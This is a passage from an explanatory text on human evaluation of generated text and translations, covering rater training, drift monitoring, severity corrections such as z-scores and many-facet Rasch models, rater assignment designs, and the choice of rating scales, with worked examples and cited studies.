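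Accuracy rose to 55 percent at most. Only training with examples produced a statistically significant gain overall, and that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. It was largest for stories, at 8.6 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. The trainings with examples also changed what workers paid attention to, as they commented more on content and suspected more of the texts.

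The result may have been weak because three practice texts are too few, or because the task had a true answer that the workers perhaps could not see. An evaluator can teach raters to deduct two points for a missing deadline because the evaluator sets that rule. But the evaluator cannot make a machine's story look different from a person's, and if the visible differences are slight, there is little to teach. The result is therefore weak evidence against training raters to score coherence or helpfulness, where the faults are usually visible in the text.

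OpenAI trained its raters because raters in an earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's web article about the 2020 study. For that study, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. They began with paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The contractors could also discuss difficult cases in a chat room, during office hours and on occasional video calls.

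The trained raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. On the summaries that the researchers had compared most often, raters and researchers chose the same one 77 percent of the time (±2 points), and pairs of researchers did so 73 percent of the time (±4 points). Choosing at random would give 50 percent. Across the whole training dataset, raters agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time and with one another 72 percent. Two years later, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported similar agreement on a much broader range of tasks, with 72.6 percent for the main group of raters and 77.3 percent for a separate group.

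These figures don't show how much the training contributed, because OpenAI also dismissed its weakest raters and had no untrained group for comparison. Strict selection may have mattered less than expected, since leaving out ratings from people with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. Taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

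Training also works less well when the criterion is vague. Bi and colleagues spent extra time on the two qualities they considered most subjective, the layout of each diagram and the visual consistency between diagrams. After training, the raters scored five explanations from outside the main set, and those who agreed too little with the group got further feedback. The pilot alpha was above 0.60 across all qualities. In the main set of 30 explanations, alpha was 0.84 for logical coherence, but 0.32 for layout and 0.30 for visual consistency.

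The pilot figure may have been an average over the seven qualities, which would have hidden the weak ones, or each quality may have passed separately because five explanations were too few to expose the problem. Bi and colleagues conclude that the definitions of these two qualities need more work. Agreement might have been lower still without the extra training, but no untrained group scored the same explanations.

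### Monitoring once the work has begun

Raters may score differently after a successful pilot because they tire or get used to what they are reading. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters' absolute scores drifted as they adjusted to the model's changing outputs during training. If raters become stricter as a system improves, its average score can stay flat.

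Evaluators usually check raters by including test items whose answers they already know. In the 2019 project, the labeling company Scale mixed such items with the real ones to estimate each rater's reliability. At first, raters could not distinguish the test items from the real ones. As the model changed, its new outputs stopped resembling the test items, so raters could in principle identify the tests. Evaluators therefore have to keep adding new test items during a long project.

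For the 2020 study, OpenAI took 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions from a shared pool and showed raters where they had disagreed. Most batches also included comparisons between summaries from the same baseline model and human-written reference summaries. The researchers tracked how often raters preferred one source to the other. Because both sources stayed the same, a change in that share would suggest that the raters' standard had moved. The raters' average scores were a weaker test of drift because they could also change as the project's other models changed.

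In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) dropped planted test items from a large annual comparison of translation systems because of their cost and because they did not reliably identify poor raters. Instead, every rater for a language pair completed the same control task once. The task took about an hour and contained translations by several systems. For most language pairs, raters marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

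The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters on the control task for eight of the language pairs. A correlation of 1 means two raters' scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Translation | Raters | Seconds per passage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40 | 0.96 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 4 | 97 | 0.85 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 62 | 0.69 |
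| English to Ukrainian | 2 | 23 | 0.64 |
| English to Italian | 7 | 101 | 0.51 |
| English to Japanese | 40 | 89 | 0.28 |
| English to Chinese | 39 | 96 | 0.23 |
| English to Maasai | 4 | 57 | 0.17 |

Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. Experience did not guarantee agreement either, as the Japanese and Chinese raters were professional translators or linguists who had evaluated machine translation before. Two other language pairs had only one rater each, which made it impossible to calculate agreement.

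A low correlation can come from careless rating, but also from translations that differ little in quality. The best system for Maasai averaged only 11.5 points out of 100, so most scores for that language were probably crowded near the bottom, where small disagreements can reverse the order. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in severity. If one rater scores every translation 20 points lower than another, their scores still correlate perfectly. The evaluator therefore also has to compare the raters' averages on the control task, and can then correct for severity statistically.

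The WMT25 control task allowed comparisons between raters, but each rater did it only once, so it could not show whether anyone's scoring changed over time. To detect such drift in the invented evaluation, the evaluator could have raters rescore ten pilot answers halfway through and again at the end, without identifying them as repeats. The evaluator would exclude these scores from the results, along with all other pilot scores.

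### Conformity and accuracy

Discussion may increase agreement among raters without making them more accurate. They may defer to the most confident person, or invent a rule that settles the argument but has little to do with quality.

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to test a version of this worry. All six pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions, and none knew what the others had decided. In the two pairs that reached the target, partners agreed with each other more than with members of the other pair. One of these pairs judged information content by how specific a reply was, while the other judged it by the reply's length and correctness. Of the remaining four pairs, two judged humanlikeness without looking at the conversation, so a reply that copied an earlier line could score high, while the other two gave such a reply a low score.

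Crowd workers then scored 400 replies using the pairs' instructions. Lee and colleagues had admitted only workers whose kappa with the researchers averaged above 0.7 in a trial. In the main task, workers who followed the same instructions agreed with one another far less, with kappas from 0.09 to 0.58. The table gives the average kappas for workers who used instructions from the four pairs that never reached the target.

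| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different instructions | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The objection is right that a high kappa within one group doesn't show that the group is measuring what others mean by the same word. But all six pairs independently decided that an appropriate reply was one that made sense in the conversation, and for that criterion it mattered little whose instructions the workers used. Lee and colleagues had deliberately kept the starting definitions simple, and the pairs diverged where those definitions were least specific. The experiment was also small, and its twelve researchers were all co-authors of the study.

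A private rule does limited harm if the evaluator is only comparing two systems in one study, because both systems face the same rule. It does more harm when readers compare results across studies, or take "information content" to mean something the raters never scored. Lee and colleagues recommend recording the discussions and publishing the instructions, so that outsiders can at least see which rule the raters followed.

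Raters moving closer to people they had never talked to would be better evidence against mere conformity. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested something close to this with professional translators, who marked errors in translated news articles and labeled each error by type and severity. These marks determine the score. Three translators marked each document independently. Then one reviewed their own marks and the other two reviewed each other's, without knowing whose marks they were seeing. Reviewers could delete, change or add errors.

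Riley and colleagues compared the translator who had worked alone with the two who had swapped. For each pair of translations of the same passage, they checked whether two translators agreed on which was better, or agreed that neither was. Agreement rose from about 53 to 57 percent for Chinese to English, and from about 57 to 65 percent for English to German. The two who swapped hadn't seen the third translator's marks, so merely deferring to each other would have given them no reason to move closer to that translator. Much of the gain probably came from spotting errors that everybody could see on a second look. Even translators who reviewed only their own work added 30 new errors for every 100 they had marked in Chinese to English, and 41 in English to German.

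The same study also found that reviewers sometimes deferred to earlier annotations. In one document per language pair, Riley and colleagues planted false errors by marking a random word or two that none of the three original raters had objected to. On average, reviewers left 12.8 percent of these unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8 percent in English to German. The medians were lower, at 8.8 and 13.5 percent, because a few reviewers accepted far more than the rest, including one who left 78.8 percent unchanged. An evaluator who has raters review earlier work can plant a few such errors to find the people who approve whatever they are shown.

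Outside raters can also test the instructions. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 pieces of advice on three criteria, after calibrating on ten shared responses. They worked in batches of at most 20 and discussed any disagreement of two points or more on their four-point scales. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.91 on two criteria and 0.76 on the third, which used the deletion test. They point out that two people who developed a rubric together are almost bound to agree.

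The authors recruited two people through Prolific who had not helped write the rubric, and had them score 191 of the responses. Agreement between the newcomers' average scores and the authors' ranged from 0.82 to 0.90, depending on the criterion, and the two sets of scores ranked nine of the models in nearly the same order. This makes it unlikely that the authors' scores depended on habits the rubric didn't spell out, but it cannot show that the rubric defines good advice correctly, because the newcomers were applying the authors' definition.

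## Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Raters usually still differ in strictness after training, so evaluators often adjust the scores. The adjustment matters when different raters score different answers, because an answer can then get a low score simply because a strict rater read it. In a crossed design, such as the invented evaluation, every rater scores every answer, so a strict rater lowers every answer's average by the same amount and the answers keep their order with or without an adjustment.

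### Z-scores

A common correction replaces each score with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below that rater's own average:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

Subtracting the mean removes severity, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in how widely raters spread their scores.

Suppose two raters score the same four answers. The lenient one gives 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the strict one gives 2, 3, 3 and 4. Their means are 4 and 3, and both sample standard deviations are 0.82. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. The evaluator can then use the same means and standard deviations to convert scores for answers that only one rater scored. A 4 from the lenient rater becomes 0, an average answer, while a 4 from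 the strict rater becomes 1.22.

The same z-score formula can erase a real difference between systems when the raters didn't see equally good answers on average. Suppose one rater sees only a strong system's answers and gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5, averaging 4.5. The other sees only a weak system's answers and gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, averaging 2.5. Both sets of scores become −0.87, −0.87, 0.87 and 0.87, with a mean of zero, so the two systems tie. Rater severity probably explains little of the original two-point gap, since two raters in the invented evaluation typically differ by only 0.45 points.

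Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found a milder form of this failure in the annual WMT comparison of translation systems, which ranked systems by z-scores. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100 in batches of up to about 100. When the batches consisted of separate sentences, nearly every batch included every system. In 2019 WMT also began using batches of whole documents, each translated by a single system, and these batches often couldn't include every system. A system batched with weak competitors then gained an advantage. In Knowles's small example, a raw score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0 if the other scores in the batch are 25, 50 and 75, but 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100.

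Knowles removed the human translations and recalculated the machine systems' z-scores. If z-scores corrected only for severity, this should not have changed the order of the remaining systems. The groups of statistically distinguishable systems changed in 1 of 21 rankings based on separate sentences. In the 25 rankings based on whole documents, the groups changed in 12 and the order of the systems changed in 18. Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems swapping ranks. But in the 2020 Chinese-to-English ranking, the winner's lead was no longer statistically significant when Knowles artificially lowered the human translation's scores. Raw averages avoid this problem because each system's average depends only on its own scores, but they don't correct for severity.

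One remedy Knowles proposes is to have every rater complete a shared set of items, like the later WMT25 control task, and calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation from that set alone. Knowles warns that this may work less well if the shared items differ from the rest, since raters may adjust their use of the scale to what they are reading.

Even if chance decides who rates what, a mean of only a few scores is a poor guide to severity. Take the variances of the invented evaluation, but suppose that each rater scores n randomly chosen answers that nobody else scores. The reliability of a raw rating is 0.50. After the evaluator subtracts each rater's mean, it is

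$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.4}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The fraction is the reliability of a rating without any severity, and the factor in brackets lowers it because severity has to be estimated from the same few answers. The result is 0.44 for 5 answers, 0.50 for 10 and 0.55 for 100, so with fewer than ten answers per rater the correction does more harm than good. Conference reviewers often have too few papers for such a correction. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who found normalizing reviewers' scores "significantly harmful".

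### The many-facet Rasch model

An excellent answer may get a 5 from a strict rater and a lenient one alike, because the scale goes no higher. A correction that adds the same number of points to all of a strict rater's scores is therefore too large near the top. The many-facet Rasch model avoids this by modeling the probability of each score:

$$\ln\frac{P_{irk}}{P_{ir(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

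Here $P_{irk}$ is the probability that rater r gives answer i the score k. The left side is the log-odds of score k relative to score k−1. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\rho_r$ is the severity of the rater (higher means stricter), and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between scores k−1 and k. Each step has its own threshold because going from 4 to 5 may be harder than going from 2 to 3.

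Quality, severity and thresholds are all measured in logits. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and the threshold between scores of 3 and 4 is 0. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 3. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1.5, so a 4 is about 4.5 times as likely.

Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, added a term for the difficulty of each exam task. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to human ratings of summaries, with a similar term for each criterion.

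Linacre and colleagues used the model on an exam for technicians who prepare tissue samples. Each of the 287 candidates was scored by three of the 15 judges and received 15 scores in all, each from 0 to 3. One candidate with a total of 25 had an estimated ability of 0.43 logits, slightly higher than the 0.41 of a candidate with a total of 33, because the first candidate's judges were stricter. The first candidate's estimate had a standard error of 0.27, so the difference is no evidence that they were better. But a pass mark of 30 on raw scores would have failed the first candidate and passed the second, even though their estimated abilities were almost equal.

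On the OpenAI summaries, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the statistical model changed the ranking of systems, which they attribute to raters' severity and how much of the scale each rater used. T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average of any model. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries.

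Severity alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a strict rater should have lowered every system's scores by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their results a proof of concept, also fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a version that included all the systems. Separate fits have a common zero point only if the analyst imposes one, so some of the change may come from the method.

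### Linking raters through shared answers

The Rasch model, like z-scores, needs a way to distinguish a strict rater from a weak set of answers. If raters A and B have scored some of the same answers, the analyst can compare them directly. If B also shares answers with C, the analyst can compare A with C through B, but each step adds noise. With 20 shared answers, as in the pilot set, the noise in the estimated severity gap between two raters is 0.20 points. Going through a third rater, with 20 shared answers at each step, raises it to 0.28.

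Raters don't always need to read the same texts. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) describes 32 students who each wrote three essays. Having all 12 judges read every essay took 1,152 ratings. A minimal plan took only 96, with each student's three essays going to three different judges, one per essay. Judges could then be compared through the students they had in common, on the assumption that a student's ability is the same in all three essays once the model allows for the difficulty of each topic. This plan gives estimates with low precision.

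If no chain connects two groups of raters, the analyst can raise or lower all the estimates in one group together without changing how well the model fits. Comparing the groups then requires an outside assumption, and Linacre recommends trying more than one. If the analyst assumes that the two raters who averaged 4.5 and 2.5 were equally strict, the whole gap is a difference in the quality of the answers they rated. Using z-scores amounts to assuming instead that the answers were equally good, which makes the whole gap a difference in severity.

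Wang and Shah prove that random assignment preserves a little information even when raters share no items. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. If one reviewer is so lenient that their paper always scores higher, the gap will still be wider when they get the better paper. Picking the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises from one half as the gap widens therefore beats a coin toss. This holds however the reviewers use the scale, provided each would score a better paper higher. The advantage may be tiny, though, so this method is no substitute for shared items.

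DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* that all raters score one common linking set when the budget allows only one rating for most answers. Wind and Jones (2018) found in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* that shrinking the linking set affected rater estimates more than examinee or task estimates, so the set shouldn't be too small.

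### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model keeps the equation that splits a score into four parts, but treats the item effects and severities as random draws, usually from normal distributions. The analyst estimates their variances from the data. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) uses such a model to adjust reviewers' scores for conference papers, and notes that one could easily add other effects, such as whether a reviewer was a student.

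This model corrects cautiously when data are scarce. Suppose a rater's n randomly assigned answers average one point below the overall mean. With the variances of the invented evaluation, the model attributes

$$\frac{n}{n+9}$$

of that point to severity and the rest to chance. The 9 comes from dividing the combined variance of items and remainder, 0.9, by the severity variance, 0.1. The correction is 0.36 points for 5 answers and 0.92 for 100.

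This cautious approach does not make up for missing links between raters. If each of the two unlinked raters had scored 100 answers, with the same averages of 4.5 and 2.5, a model that assumed random assignment would attribute 0.92 points of each rater's distance from the overall mean to severity. This would shrink the difference between the systems from 2 points to about 0.17.

The mixed-effects model gives its results in points on the rating scale, which most readers will find easier to interpret than logits, but in this simple form it ignores the scale's upper and lower limits. If the model fits poorly, a mixed-effects analyst can add another term. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, a Rasch analyst instead keeps the model and treats the poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured.

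In their basic forms, both models give each rater a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may be harsher on some subjects than others, and that their severity may depend on the order in which they rate. If a rater grows stricter during the week, or dislikes only second-person stories, a single correction will be too large for some answers and too small for others.

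### Assigning raters to prevent the problem

An evaluator who is comparing systems can avoid much of this by having the same rater score every system's answer to a prompt. If the answers have item effects $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the rater has severity s, then the difference between their scores is

$$(q_1 + s + e_1) - (q_2 + s + e_2) = (q_1 - q_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the remainders. The severity cancels, and nobody has to estimate it.

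Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested how much such assignments help. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, as in the later re-annotation study. The English-to-German data covered 15 systems and 7 raters, and the English-to-Chinese data covered 13 systems and 6 raters, counting a human translation as a system in each. Three raters scored each translation, for a total of nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

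The raters often ranked the systems differently on a single document, but any two raters agreed more, on average, when ranked over all the documents they shared. On a coefficient that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, average agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.69 for German and from 0.29 to 0.85 for Chinese.

Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies, usually 250 for each method, by choosing different raters from the three available for each translation. They then measured how often a repeat of a study would support its conclusions. This measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of ordered pairs of studies using the same method in which every statistically significant difference in the first study points the same way in the second, whether or not it is significant there. Suppose the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and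 C significantly better than D. If the second has A ahead of B but D ahead of C, the pair fails. A pair passes automatically if the first study finds no significant differences, so a high value is impressive only if the studies also find significant differences between systems.

Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning translations:

- One rater scored all the systems' translations of a document.
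- One rater scored equally many translations from every system, but possibly of different documents.
- Raters scored translations without any such restriction.

The first method roughly doubled stability for English to German compared with the third, and gave a large gain for English to Chinese. The second method was much better than no restriction but generally worse than the first, presumably because it balances severity but not document difficulty or a rater's tastes in a particular subject.

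Dividing the ratings equally among raters made the German rankings more stable, but the Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training, though only one of their two datasets directly supports equal shares. For a fixed number of ratings, scoring each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than scoring half as many documents twice.

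Z-scores usually helped a little in well-designed studies and considerably more in badly designed ones. For English to Chinese, they could make up for having no restriction on who rated what. These results are consistent with Knowles, because the simulations assigned translations at random, so raters probably saw sets of similar quality. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) later used the same normalization.

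Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking may still be wrong, as it could be if all the raters shared a bias.

### When the strict rater is right

A strict rater may be the one who notices real faults. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-examine English-to-Russian translations from WMT24. They marked an average of 4.66 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 for the original raters, and spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds.

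The experts' average scores were 5 to 11 points lower than the original ratings on the 100-point scale, depending on the system. If the experts had only been stricter, the drop should have been about the same for every system. They also sorted the eight systems into seven statistically distinct groups, while the original ratings of the same passages gave only two. Attributing all the extra errors to strictness would have discarded some of the information that distinguished the systems.

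Popov and colleagues report that the experts found 90 percent of the errors the original raters had marked, while the original raters found only 21 percent of the errors the experts marked. The 90 percent figure is probably too high, because passages in which the original raters had marked no errors counted as completely covered. The experts also used a different scoring method that gave fluency more weight, which could explain part of the difference in scores. A third group used essentially the original method but spent about 2.5 minutes per passage, and still marked an average of 3.34 errors. This suggests that careful reading explains much of the gap, although Popov and colleagues concede that nobody can measure objectively whether the extra errors were real.

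In general, however, strictness is not good evidence of accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and measures of rating habits such as leniency. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that the strictest rater is either careless or the most perceptive.

An evaluator can learn more from the pattern of a rater's scores than from their average. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 answers have a 2-point mistake that only a specialist would notice. A specialist will average 0.4 points below the other raters, and so will a rater who takes 0.4 points off every answer. Adding 0.4 points to every score fully corrects the uniformly strict rater's scores, but it makes the specialist's scores 0.4 points too high for the 80 sound answers and removes part of the penalty that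 the 20 faulty ones deserve.

The evaluator can distinguish the two by comparing each rater's scores with the other raters' average on each answer. The uniformly strict rater scores every answer lower by about the same amount, while the specialist scores only a few answers much lower. Analysts who use the Rasch model can look for the same pattern in its fit statistics, which show when a rater's scores vary more than the model predicts. Erratic rating can also cause poor fit, so the evaluator should read the answers the rater scored low, or ask for the rater's reasons, before correcting or removing any scores.

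Differences in severity add error to a comparison of answers when chance decides which answers the strict rater scores. But severity is useful information if the evaluator wants to know how satisfied readers will be, since some readers are hard to please. Z-scores would remove that information because they set every reader's average to zero. If the question is whether a system's advice is good enough to publish, severity correction can put the raters on a common standard, but the evaluator still has to set the pass mark using anchor examples or expert judgment.

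## Rating scales and comparisons

A rater who never gives a 5 may be strict or may not know what a 5 means. Results depend heavily on the rating scale and on whether raters score outputs or compare them. Suppose raters judge the coherence of a short story about a woman who returns a library book forty years late. The story is easy to follow, but the librarian's name changes from Ruth to Anna halfway through.

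### One story, eight instruments

The table shows how a careful rater might evaluate this story with each instrument. MQM stands for Multidimensional Quality Metrics and ESA for Error Span Annotation.

| Instrument | What the rater does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point item, ends labeled | Picks a number from 1 (not at all coherent) to 5 (completely coherent) | 4 |
| Five-point item, every point described | Picks the description that fits, "one slip that does not affect the plot" | 4 |
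| Slider | Drags a marker along a line from 0 to 100 | 78 |
| Magnitude estimation | Reads a reference story worth 100 and gives this one a number in proportion | 80 |
| MQM | Marks the name change as a minor error of consistency | −1 |
| ESA | Marks the name change as a minor error, then scores the whole story from 0 to 100 | 82 |
| Choice between two outputs | Reads another story for the same prompt and picks the more coherent one | Win or loss |
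| Best-worst scaling | Reads three other stories as well and picks the most and the least coherent of the four | Best, worst or neither |

With only the ends labeled, two raters may both notice the name change but give different scores, because each has to decide whether to deduct one point or two. Describing every point settles this if the descriptions cover the faults that occur. Some evaluators describe only some of the points. The WMT conference that used the control task for translators also had people rate answers to open-ended questions, such as a request for a news article. It gave these raters a scale from 1 to 7 but described only 1, 3, 5 and 7 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*). For coherence, a 5 allowed a few logical gaps and a 7 allowed none. The library story would probably get a 6, which had no description.

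A slider has finer steps, but raters may use only a few of them. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that language models scoring texts from 0 to 100 often choose multiples of 5 or 10. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the campaign ads in one dataset either a 1 or an 8. A chart of the scores would show whether human raters do something similar.

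In magnitude estimation, raters score each story against a reference set at 100, so a story that seems twice as coherent gets 200 and one that seems half as coherent gets 50. Analysts usually take logarithms of the scores, so that going from 50 to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The method works best when raters have some sense of what "twice as much" means, and it is doubtful that they do for coherence.

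Under MQM, the rater marks each error and gives it a category and a severity. The score is the sum of the penalties, −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one. If the story also said that the woman had borrowed the book only last year, the rater would probably add a major error, for a total of −6. The maximum score is 0, so a dull story without errors scores higher than a gripping one with one error. Longer stories also have more room for errors, so totals are hard to compare unless the texts are of similar length.

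ESA raters also mark errors as minor or major, but then decide for themselves how much the errors matter. WMT25 used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the others. A rater's severity still affects the final score under ESA and the number of errors marked under MQM. Both methods come from translation, where raters can check the text against the source. To use either on a story, an evaluator first has to define what counts as an error.

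### Likert items and Likert scales

In survey research, a Likert scale consists of several statements about the same quality, and the score is the sum of the answers. A rater might respond to these statements about the library story on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- The events follow from one another. (4)
- The characters stay consistent. (3)
- I often lost track of what was happening. (1)

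The last statement is negative, so the evaluator reverses its score from 1 to 5. The total is 12 out of 15. Each statement by itself is a Likert item.

Researchers who evaluate generated text often call any single question with numbered answers a Likert scale, as Kocmi and colleagues do with their seven-point questions. In *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences and found deviations from good practice in the use of such scales.

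Averaging a rater's answers to several questions reduces the effect of misreading any one of them. Suppose that half of the 0.4 remainder variance in the invented evaluation, or 0.2, comes from how raters understand the question. Averaging three questions would cut this to about 0.07 and raise the reliability of one rater's score from 0.50 to 0.58. Keeping the single question and adding a second rater would raise it to 0.67, because averaging two raters also reduces the effects of severity and personal taste. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore usually add raters before adding questions, unless reading the text takes much longer than answering.

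### Ordinal and interval data

Data are ordinal if the numbers show only the order, so that a 4 is better than a 3 by some unknown amount. Data are interval if equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured, as with degrees Celsius.

Two of the scales that Kocmi and colleagues used for summaries differ in how evenly their steps are spaced. For coverage, a 7 means the summary includes all the key points, a 5 about two thirds of them, a 3 about a third and a 1 none, so the steps are roughly equal. For faithfulness to the source, a 5 means a small part of the summary lacks support, but a 3 means more than half of it does. The step from 5 to 3 is much larger than the step from 7 to 5, so two summaries rated 7 and 3 average 5 but are, on average, less faithful than a summary rated 5.

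Averages can also conceal how the scores are spread. Suppose two systems each answer 100 requests for advice.

| System | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 3.4 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 46 | 3.4 |

If a 3 is good enough, all of A's answers pass but only 66 of B's do. If users need at least a 4, 58 of B's answers pass and 40 of A's do. The median, the middle score when all the scores are in order, is 3 for A and 4 for B.

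Researchers have long disputed whether ordinal scores should be averaged. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced the terms "ordinal" and "interval" in 1946, thought that strictly speaking they should not, but conceded that averaging them often gave useful results. The objection is that the numbers from 1 to 5 are arbitrary, because any other increasing numbers could represent the same judgments. If the lowest score means advice that could hurt someone, an evaluator might reasonably count it as −3 instead of 1. System B's mean would then fall to 2.2, while A's would stay at 3.4. An evaluator who valued outstanding answers could instead count the top score as 7, which would raise B's mean to 4.32.

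Defenders of averaging reply that the alternatives lose information. If a new version of system A turned five of its 3s into 4s, its median would still be 3, but its mean would rise to 3.45. The numbers assigned to the points on the scale also often make no difference to the ranking. Suppose that, for every point on the scale, one system's share of answers scoring at or above that point is at least as large as the other's. Its mean will then be at least as high, whatever increasing numbers the evaluator uses. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because A has more answers scoring at least 3 and B has more scoring at least 4.

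The objection therefore matters mainly when the shares cross. Someone then has to decide how much worse a 1 is than a 2 for the people who will use the system. Fitting a many-facet Rasch model doesn't remove the need for that decision, because the model's thresholds measure how readily raters give each score, not how much harm a bad answer does.

### Experiments on the choice of scale

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four methods of judging chatbot replies. They took 50 Reddit conversations, each with one human reply and replies from three models. A separate group of 40 Mechanical Turk workers used each method to judge readability and coherence. The first group used a six-point scale. The second used magnitude estimation, scoring replies from 0 to 999 relative to the human reply, which was always worth 100. The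 third used a variant in which an automatic formula set the value of the human reply. The fourth ranked the replies from best to worst.

The table gives intraclass correlations, for which 1 means that raters separate the replies without error. The first number in each pair is consistency, which leaves out differences in how severely raters score, and the second is agreement, which includes those differences as error. The last column gives the correlation between the workers' readability and coherence scores.

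| Instrument | Readability | Coherence | Average minutes | Correlation of the two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point item | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 33 | 0.10 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference worth 100 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 42.8 | 0.79 |
| Magnitude estimation, computed reference | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 43 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 32.5 | 0.50 |

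Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales give more consistent ratings than Likert items or ranking. The continuous scale with a reference worth 100 was clearly the most consistent, but the one with a computed reference was slightly less consistent on coherence than the six-point item. The comparison is also uneven because they normalized the magnitude estimates on a logarithmic scale, which may have removed some of the differences in severity between raters. Ranking removes these differences automatically because every rater assigns the same set of ranks. But ranking also cannot show that all the replies in one conversation are better than those in another, and such differences help raters agree under the other methods.

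The last column is more worrying because it shows that, under magnitude estimation, workers who found a reply readable nearly always found it coherent. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a number already in view. If the workers all started from the same value of 100 and adjusted it to fit a general impression, they would agree closely without judging the two criteria separately.

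These correlations probably describe the average of all 40 workers, since they mostly fall when Santhanam and Shaikh divide the workers into smaller groups. If so, a single worker's readability ratings had a reliability of about 0.07 on the six-point item and 0.32 with a reference worth 100. With three workers per reply, the reliabilities would be about 0.18 and 0.59. Few evaluators can afford 40 raters per item, so the choice of instrument may matter more to them than the 40-worker correlations suggest.

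Differences in group size also weaken the finding that workers who had never evaluated chatbots were more reliable than those who had. The inexperienced groups were larger under every instrument, 33 workers against 7 in one case, and the average of a larger group is more reliable.

The fixed reference follows RankME, which Novikova and colleagues introduced in 2018 for goal-oriented dialogue systems. Santhanam and Shaikh cite that study as another in which continuous scales produced more consistent ratings. But their own magnitude estimation both replaced the six-point scale with a wide range of numbers and added a reference reply with a fixed value, so the gain in consistency may have come from the reference. If it did, an evaluator could get much of the gain by showing an anchor example next to an ordinary five-point item. Santhanam and Shaikh planned to test continuous scales without a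 reference value later.

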